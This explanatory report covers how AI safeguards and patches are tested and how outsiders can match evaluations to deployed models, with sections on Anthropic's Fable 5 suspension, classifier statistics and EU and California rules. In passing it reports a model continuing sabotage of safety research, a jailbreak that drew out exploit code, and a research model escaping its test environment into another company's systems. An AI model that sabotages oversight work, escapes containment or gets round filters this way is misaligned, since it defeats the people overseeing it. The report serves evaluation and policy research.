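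Earlier content in a conversation can also change a model's behavior more generally. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 never sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. When the testers inserted earlier steps in which the model appeared to have begun the sabotage, it actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. The institute cautions that such transcripts may never occur in real use. But under fallback, one model regularly continues a conversation that another started, and testing each model separately does not cover that.

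The audits run with safeguards on provide only limited evidence about how a model reacts to being blocked. In the June audit, Opus took over from Fable 5 after a block, so Fable 5 did not have to respond to it. In the September audit, classifiers could stop Mythos 5.1 without another model taking over, but the investigator simulated all the tools. Reactions to a block matter most when an agent has real tools and other ways to reach its goal.

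### Whether to assess the weights or the system

There are good reasons to concentrate on the bare model, as Anthropic does. Filters can fail, customers with special access get fewer of them, and a company may change them every few weeks, whereas a finding about the weights holds until the weights change. Anthropic's staff also use the model, often with access to valuable code and research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from misaligned conduct as unlikely in outside use compared with internal use. Anthropic has separate blocking classifiers for its internal deployments, but Fable's public safeguards were designed to stop outsiders from getting help with weapons or hacking, not to prevent misaligned conduct.

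However, the audit of the bare model is less complete than this argument requires. If the main concern is that a filter will fail, testers should examine how the model behaves after someone gets past the filter. Anthropic acknowledges that its September audit used jailbreaks mostly to study misuse and did not look for subtler changes in the model's behavior after a jailbreak.

Testing the bare model can also exaggerate what the public can do with it. In some September investigations, the investigator wrote part of the model's private reasoning for it, which commercial customers cannot do. Customers also see behavior that differs from the bare model's when a classifier routes the conversation to Opus, or when a system prompt changes how the model responds to someone in distress.

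Whether to measure the model's tendency or the outcome depends on the decision the evidence has to support. A company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised on its own research needs to know the tendency, because it cannot count on a filter to recognize sabotage. A hospital choosing a product for its patients needs to know the outcome, including what the fallback model does. For agents with tools, even the tendency has to be measured with the filters running, because only those tests include what the agent does after a block. If the company records each action before and after the filter acts, the same runs show both attempted and completed violations.

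## How companies test a system again after a patch

A company that patches a deployed system must decide quickly which earlier tests to repeat, because attackers can use the fault until the patch is ready. In June 2026, Anthropic had to make this decision while its two newest models were offline.

### The suspension and repair of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for three days when the US government put them under export controls. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

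According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic tested how much capability the bypass exposed. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5. The comparison supports this conclusion for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but it doesn't establish what someone using the bypass might have found in other software.

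Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior, and found that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

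The announcement gives neither the number of trials behind the 99% figure nor a false positive rate. It says only that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's retest, in which Fable 5 lost about 10 points on a software benchmark, gives a better idea of how much the patch reduces performance. Anthropic also published no figures from CAISI's tests and did not report whether it had rerun the attacks testers tried before launch.

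Rerunning those attacks matters most if the new classifier replaced an old one, because it might miss attacks that the old one caught. If Anthropic instead added it to the old classifiers, and any one of them can block a request, everything they blocked before is still blocked, so the miss rate can't rise for any kind of attack. Anthropic calls the classifier "improved", which could describe either case.

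Anthropic criticized the suspension in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order. It objected that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and argued that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. By that standard, it said, developers could hardly release new models at all, since every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

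Many users had the opposite complaint about Fable's safeguards, which was that they blocked too much. The repair made that problem worse.

### What the classifiers are supposed to block

To count a filter's errors, testers need to know which requests it should block. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what it wants the cybersecurity classifiers to do:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
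|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow |

Anthropic blocks requests that don't look clearly safe, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these precautionary blocks a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

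Anthropic believes the Amazon technique reached only this margin and produced routine defensive work. The block rate of over 99% therefore applies to behavior that the company considers unlikely to be dangerous, and does not measure how often the classifiers stop someone who is building ransomware.

The third row of the table also makes the error rates ambiguous. If a filter blocks a low-risk request, one tester may count it as a success and another as a false positive. Reporting a separate block rate for each category would avoid this.

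Anthropic has also drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other three factors. Amazon's finding would presumably get a 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

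A jailbreak's severity score can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### How much a 99% block rate can prove

Suppose a filter's true miss rate on some technique is 1%. The chance that it blocks all of 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If testers run 300 trials and see no misses, they can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The same reasoning gives limits for other results:

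| Trials | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.6% |

A block rate of "over 99%" could come from any of these rows, so readers need the number of trials to judge how reliable that figure is.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten versions of an attack and ran each 30 times. If the wording alone decides whether the filter catches an attack, the 300 trials count as only ten independent ones. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 26% instead of 1%.

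Even a well-founded limit applies only to the technique that the testers tried.

### The cost in harmless requests

Suppose a new classifier raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Out of a million harmless requests, the system now blocks 5,000 instead of 1,000. If 100 other requests use the reported technique and the classifier stops 99 of them, the company blocks about 40 additional harmless requests for each attack it prevents. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks would have done. False positives are less of a problem for Fable 5, because most users whose requests are blocked still get an answer from a fallback model.

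A small test can easily miss such an increase in false positives. If the false positive rate is 0.5%, a test of 300 harmless requests has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of finding none. The test also has to include the kinds of work that the new classifier is likely to affect. A test with only recipe and travel questions would not have found the additional blocks in debugging.

### Constitutional Classifiers, version by version

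Anthropic has published more detailed tests of an earlier series of filters that it designed to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. These *Constitutional Classifiers* are language models that check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

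The strongest human test was of a different version, an early prototype. Over more than 3,000 hours, 405 invited testers attacked it, and none found a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, which took each of them an estimated 33 hours or more.

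Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) warns that neither result came from the classifiers the company was about to deploy. The new ones were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to defeat. Anthropic compared the old and new classifiers on the same stored attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding faults. The old system blocked 93.1% of the attacks and the new one blocked 98.3%.

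This is good evidence that the new version could still stop the known attacks its predecessor stopped. It is weaker evidence that the new version was four times as hard to beat, because the participants had looked for weaknesses in an early version.

This can bias a comparison. As an extreme example, suppose filters A and B each miss 5% of all attacks, independently of each other. If testers collect only attacks that got past A and run both filters on them, A will catch none and B will catch 95%, although the two are equally good. Anthropic's test was far less one-sided, since the older system blocked most of the attacks, but any bias probably favored the new version. Only new attacks on the new version can correct for this. Anthropic had people attack the new version before release, and they found several jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model would.

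Block rates also depend heavily on the questions. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked only 64.6% of the questions on WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% there, because WMDP excludes the most dangerous questions.

### A patch in under an hour

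The same report describes an experiment on how well a quick repair works. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from past attacks and split them in half by date. It had language models write variations on the attacks in the older half, trained a classifier on these variations, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

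Dividing the prompts by date makes the test realistic, because a company trains a patch on past attacks and uses it against future ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were still attacking the old classifier. Attackers facing the new one would have adapted to it, and more of them would probably have succeeded.

As with Fable 5, training the classifier to stop one kind of attack also made it block more legitimate work in the same field. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after the repair. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably lower this rate.

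Anthropic researchers described the next generation of filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A first check that uses little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. Testers attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours.

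The newer filters also use probes. Anthropic has to train a probe separately for each model, so tests of an old probe don't cover the new one.

### Regression suites and the drift statistic

A *regression suite* is a stored set of test cases that developers run on every new version to check whether anything that used to work has broken. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend running each update of a deployed system on two sets of requests. One set stays the same so that developers can compare versions case by case. The other contains new kinds of requests, because good results on a fixed set may only mean that developers have tuned the system to it.

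They also propose a simple measure of how much an update changes. Let g(x) be the type of outcome that a system gives for request x, such as an answer, a refusal or an escalation to a human. The *drift* between version t and version t + 1 is the probability that the outcome type differs:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Developers estimate it as the share of requests in the regression suite whose outcome type changes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests:

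| Outcome in the old version | New version answers | New version falls back | New version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 930 | 18 | 2 | 950 |
| Fallback | 20 | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 950 | 43 | 7 | 1,000 |

The outcome changes for 18 + 2 + 20 = 40 requests, a drift of 4%. This drift is not visible in the totals, because both versions answer 950 requests. The 20 requests that used to trigger a fallback and now get an answer need particular attention, because some may be attacks that the old filter caught.

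On the same set, the share of requests with any given outcome, such as the refusal rate, can't change by more than the drift D, which is 4 percentage points in the example. If a requirement depends only on outcome types and the old version met it by a margin wider than D, the new version meets it too.

Comparing a model's responses before and after a patch requires a baseline, because language models generate text partly at random. If a model refuses a certain request 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will give different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Developers can run the old version twice, measure how often the outcomes differ, and compare that rate with the rate of differences between the old and patched versions.

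Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can't detect a change in what an answer says if its type stays the same. It would have missed several patches described earlier. Fable's hidden safeguard was designed to make some answers worse without refusing, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made answers more flattering. If a company replaces the fallback model, flagged requests still fall back, so drift can be zero even though those answers all come from different weights. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content of answers as well.

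### Two versions running side by side

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco updates the filters it provides to other businesses. Cisco installs each new version next to the old one and never alters a filter that is in use. It moves customers over gradually, so it can quickly return them to the old version if something goes wrong.

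The amount of testing depends on the type of change. For an urgent repair, Cisco's analysts write a rule that looks for a fixed pattern of text. They run it on all the prompts in the company's database and inspect every verdict that differs from the previous version's. The effect of such a rule is easy to predict. But a retrained machine-learning model can change its verdict on requests unrelated to the repair, so Cisco tests it over several days or weeks.

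Cisco first tests a new filter on stored prompts, then runs it in *shadow mode*, where it classifies real traffic but its results have no effect. Before moving customers to the new version, Cisco checks how it has changed the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all requests flagged.

Shadow mode can reveal false positives that no stored test set contains. But because the new filter doesn't block anything in this mode, developers can't see how users or agents respond to a block, such as by rewording the request or looking for another route. They can observe that only once the filter starts blocking for at least some users.

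Swanda and colleagues point out that the labels on harmless test prompts must be more accurate than the filter. If a company wants a false positive rate of 0.1% but 1% of its "harmless" prompts are really attacks, a perfect filter will appear to have a rate of 1%. They do not report how many regressions the process has caught, so their paper is better evidence of what careful testing involves than of how well it works.

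### Results with and without safeguards

A company can avoid repeating some tests if it has measured the model and its safeguards separately. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both what a model can do when it refuses nothing and what users can get from it with its safeguards on. Either result alone can mislead:

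| | Safeguards reliably stop dangerous requests | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Possibly safe for now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Model has dangerous abilities | Possibly safe behind an API, if the weights stay secret | Unsafe to release without stronger safeguards |

If a company publishes only results with safeguards on, readers can't tell whether a system that passes would also pass without them. This matters when someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak. Readers also can't tell whether the safeguards work if the company publishes only results without them.

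Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. Their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two models as equally dangerous.

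In the same work, they surveyed what developers had published about their models' dangerous abilities:

| Developer | Models | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | One vague sentence, with no configuration stated | One vague sentence, with no configuration stated |
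| Alibaba | Qwen | No | Basic results only |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | No | No |

Only OpenAI had reported both, but when the survey appeared, it had not yet published a comparable report on o3, the model behind its Deep Research product. Anthropic had not specified how often a "low-refusal" model refuses, so readers could not tell how close the test results came to the model's full ability. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them no other access.

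These findings describe early 2025. Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models include some results with safeguards and some without, but rarely both for the same test. For example, Anthropic published cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5 without safeguards, but inferred Fable 5's performance from how often the classifiers fired.

Publishing detailed results about weapons could help people who want to cause harm, and a company may have to train a separate helpful-only model to get those results. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, and share the details with approved government bodies.

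Reporting results both with and without safeguards makes patches easier to evaluate. A new filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the results without safeguards still hold and the company has to repeat only the tests with safeguards. After further training, it has to repeat both sets of tests.

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a scorecard that measured each risk before and after safety measures. OpenAI later divided the evidence into Capabilities Reports, on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and Safeguards Reports, on whether the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both before advising the company's leaders on a release. Adding a filter should therefore require only a new Safeguards Report.

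### OpenAI's reviews before each wider release

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safety measures from training to public release. The company tightened its requirements after an incident in July, when one of its research models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages:

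| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Evidence from one stage isn't enough for the next, because the protections change. A model that was safe in an isolated environment may not be safe once it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

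Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays real programming sessions to measure how the model tends to behave. The classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons have the same configuration for employees as in the public product, so customers could run into the same problems that employees do.

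Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and, for its most advanced models, uses automated attacks to check the safeguards again. Outside organizations also test the most capable models. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

These reviews take place when a model is about to reach more people. Adding a filter or system prompt to a product that is already public doesn't move the model to another stage, so the rule about stages doesn't by itself require a review. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o went to people who were already using the model. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report instead requires a designated officer to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken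 its argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The company monitors lasting changes to the safeguards, among other things.

A *safety case* could help a company decide what to test again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. Suppose a company argues that the public can't get dangerous hacking help from its system because the classifier catches nearly all such requests, the fallback model lacks the necessary skill, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. The company needs new evidence for the first claim if it replaces the classifier, and for the second if it replaces the fallback model.

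OpenAI calls such arguments an "aspirational north star." It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. Its first guidelines apply to training runs, not to patches in products already on sale.

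## Whether outsiders can match an evaluation to the system in use

A company that retests a patched system can look up exactly which weights, prompt and filters it tested. A customer or researcher outside the company usually has only the published report and whatever the API returns. To apply the report's results to the answers they receive, outsiders need three things:

1. The report names the exact snapshot that the company tested.
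2. The API returns an identifier that matches that name.
3. Some evidence shows that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the answer are the ones in the test.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call such a connection a *chain of custody*, a term from the handling of criminal evidence. They looked for one at nine model developers and seven hosts (cloud services that run other companies' models). They used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. They answered 29 questions for each developer, with four more for hosts. One of them did all the scoring, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

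| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that always refers to the same snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the tested snapshot in its safety report | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |
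| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these companies test extensively, but it is hard to connect the results to a product. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not specify which of them produced the scores.

Anthropic is the partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate a capability limit, but a customer can't reproduce those scores.

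No developer provides the third item on the list. The identifier an API returns is the company's own statement about what it served. Abraham and Bucknall stress that missing public evidence doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong.

### Names that outlast what they refer to

An *alias* is a model name that the company can redirect to a new version. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat referred to ten documented releases in succession over 19 months. A developer who tested the first release and never changed the name in the program would have ended up using the tenth.

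Anthropic has stopped using aliases for its newer models. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each name has referred to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". "Configuration" here doesn't include the filters, which can change under the same name. A developer therefore can't tell from the name Fable 5 whether a result predates the cybersecurity classifier introduced in July 2026.

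Filters could have version names too. Swanda and colleagues describe a central program at Cisco that already sends each customer's requests to a particular version of a filter. A company with such a system could return the filter's version name with the answer.

The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the deployed files that changes whenever they do. Old versions stay available, so an evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that companies could tie evaluations to fixed versions if they chose to. However, a hash covers only the files used to calculate it, which may not include a filter running elsewhere. A user who can't inspect the files also has to trust the host to report the right hash.

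### The same model on different hosts

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not. If the services are otherwise the same and the filter only blocks, a proof that the model never prints card numbers would carry over from OpenAI's API to Azure, but a measured task completion rate would not.

Anthropic has promised that a given snapshot is identical across all platforms, but hosts can still limit how customers use it. Anthropic's release notes (2026) list a limit of one million tokens (pieces of text) for Opus 4.8 on its own API and two other platforms, but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. Results from a test on documents of 500,000 tokens therefore can't apply to Opus 4.8 on Foundry.

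Hosts may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can change the model's answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model.

A much larger difference appears in *the name is not the model*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, using the same model name and system prompt. Eleven language models graded the answers, and by their median grade Gemini gave harmful help with 57% of requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

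The author then compared two routes within OpenRouter that both reported the same dated version. On 25 requests, one route complied and the other refused, and the reverse never happened. Under the same label, the model's compliance rate through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days. With 100 requests each time, chance alone would almost never produce such a large fall.

The cause remains unknown. Turning off Google's adjustable content filters made almost no difference, so those filters do not explain the refusals on Google's side. A hidden system prompt, another filter or different weights could explain them. The test covers one model and one forwarding service, OpenRouter, which also supplied the route labels. It shows that a version label does not always identify a system's safety behavior, but it does not measure how often this happens.

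### Thirteen providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached the same conclusion as Abraham and Bucknall, based on documents from 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None of the providers had a complete public chain. Besides a named snapshot and a matching identifier, the audit looked for a clear account of which changes lead a company to re-evaluate or to narrow its earlier safety claims.

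The paper also reports four small tests of deployed systems, and each leaves several explanations open:

| What the researchers probed | Why the cause stays uncertain |
|---|---|
| Answers that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing | The weights, the system prompt or a later rewriting step could do this |
| DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) | The hosts may differ in version, precision, prompt or filters |
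| One deployment in several languages | The weights or a filter may handle some languages worse |
| The same prompts over 30 days, with random sampling turned off | The company may have updated any part, or the serving hardware may have introduced small differences |

The right-hand column lists possible causes, not findings. According to the paper, outsiders can't tell which cause applies, because no public record ties the deployed system to a tested version. A regulator who sees a safety failure in one language can't tell whether the original evaluation missed it or a later patch introduced it.

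### Checking the answers instead of the name

Outsiders could ignore names and compare answers by sending the same prompts at two times, or to two services, and testing whether the answers differ by more than chance. Small changes take many requests to detect. If a filter's miss rate rises from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 forbidden requests before the change and 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

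In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied whether customers can detect when a company secretly substitutes a cheaper model. They concluded that methods relying on software alone are fundamentally unreliable. Tests of a model's output text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

A dishonest company could also recognize an audit and serve the right model only during the audit. In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, *Trust from afar* found that a well-chosen mix of prompts exposed one such switching scheme immediately, but that no statistical test alone can rule out switching. The paper proposes attaching a *zero-knowledge proof* to each response. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, in this case the model's weights.

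Text tests can also wrongly indicate that a provider has swapped its model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this can happen when the provider adds a system prompt that changes the model's text enough. The false alarm may still be useful to someone who wants to know whether an old evaluation still applies, since a new prompt can invalidate the result as surely as new weights can.

Proof about the weights alone would not be enough to match an evaluation to the system in use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would pass the same check of their weights, although only Fable blocks requests to write exploits. The proof would also have to cover the prompt, filters and routing.

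Contract terms can also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that either restrict *benchmarking* (testing models to compare them) or ban competing uses in language broad enough to include it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

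### When should a change require a new evaluation?

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change. Abraham and Bucknall want to replace such words with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Carry out a full new evaluation |
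| Drift | A large enough change in the answers to a big set of standard prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or certain other parts | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would cover changes that Anthropic's model names don't reflect. The company would have to disclose the new classifier of July 2026 and the later change of fallback model for biology requests, even if no one had measured a difference in behavior.

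The other two triggers need thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to regulators. A low threshold produces false alarms, about 18 a year by chance if a regulator tests for drift every day at the 5% significance level. With a high threshold, the regulator can miss a serious change that affects few requests, such as a filter that stops catching one kind of attack.

Thresholds on the size of a change also apply whether a score rises or falls. The drop that Mercor measured in Fable 5's software score could set off the capability trigger and require a full evaluation of dangerous abilities, even though the likely cause was extra blocking. Abbas and colleagues instead use their drift statistic to find requests that someone should inspect. They don't treat a change in outcomes as a failure, because an update may improve them. An outsider could do much of this too, since refusals and fallbacks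 are visible in the API's responses.

Companies may also tune their systems to the standard prompts while behavior changes on other prompts. Regulators could rotate the prompts or let qualified outsiders use secret ones. Abraham and Bucknall expect these measures to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Urgent repairs are a harder problem because a thorough evaluation of a serious risk can take a month, while Anthropic has built an emergency classifier in under an hour. If the law required the evaluation first, attackers could keep using the fault until it was finished. The component trigger avoids this because a company can disclose a change after making it. Under the capability trigger, regulators could let a company install a patch that only blocks answers before testing it. Such a patch usually leaves bans on content intact, so the later tests could focus on false positives, unfinished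 tasks and how agents react to being blocked.

All three triggers assume that a company makes distinct changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would keep adjusting their weights as people use them. The post suggests limiting how far such a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, automatically re-evaluating it if it passes that limit, and logging what it has learned. According to the post, leading models probably won't learn this way soon.

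### What European rules require when a filter changes

Article 55(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft and attack, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code relevant to patches, requires a company to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and to update the report if that explanation "has been materially undermined".

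Under this rule, adding a stricter filter normally requires no update, because it doesn't undermine an argument that the model is safe enough. Removing a filter that the argument relied on clearly does require one. If a company replaces one filter with another that misses different attacks, it has to judge for itself whether the difference is material.

The timing is also unclear. If "a deliberate change to a model" triggers an update, the company must finish a full risk assessment before it releases the change, but it is unclear whether a new filter is a change to the model. The glossary suggests that it is, because versions with "different safety and/or security mitigations" count as versions of the same model, and the Code lists input and output filters among such mitigations. But the introduction says that the chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", and a filter that runs separately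 from the weights looks more like part of a system.

The examples leave the matter open as well. The Code lists further training, new tools and more computing power per answer as ways a model's abilities or tendencies can change, but it does not list filters. It does list less effective safeguards as a reason to review the company's overall safety framework, which is a separate document. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that include models whose "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. A company that had replaced every filter but left the weights alone could argue that this exception applies.

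The AI Office should still learn more than the public does. The report must include the system prompt and describe how the safeguards differ between versions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. Companies publish only a summary, and only where it helps assess or reduce the risks. The Code asks for descriptions but not technical proof that the described system is the one answering users.

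It also gives outside testers some of the protection that Abraham and Bucknall want. Companies must give selected independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already judged safe. Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as they follow certain rules. Evaluators with both versions could measure the effect of the safeguards directly.

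### California's law and the approval of planned changes

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This requirement is already in effect, according to the National Law Review.

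The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could therefore adopt a rule that filter changes never count, or that they count if the miss rate rises above a certain level.

The definitions support both readings. The law identifies a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and adding a filter in front of the weights doesn't train that model. But the law also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that produces outputs from inputs, which could describe the weights and filters together.

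Even a new report might not help an outsider match results to a product, because the law doesn't require it to identify the tested snapshot or the version of its filters. The report must state the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It might apply to a company that keeps advertising a filter it has removed, but it doesn't require companies to announce ordinary changes.

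Medical regulation offers a way to settle such questions in advance. Abraham and Bucknall cite medical devices, aviation and drugs as fields that already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical software product. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and the results each must achieve. It can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

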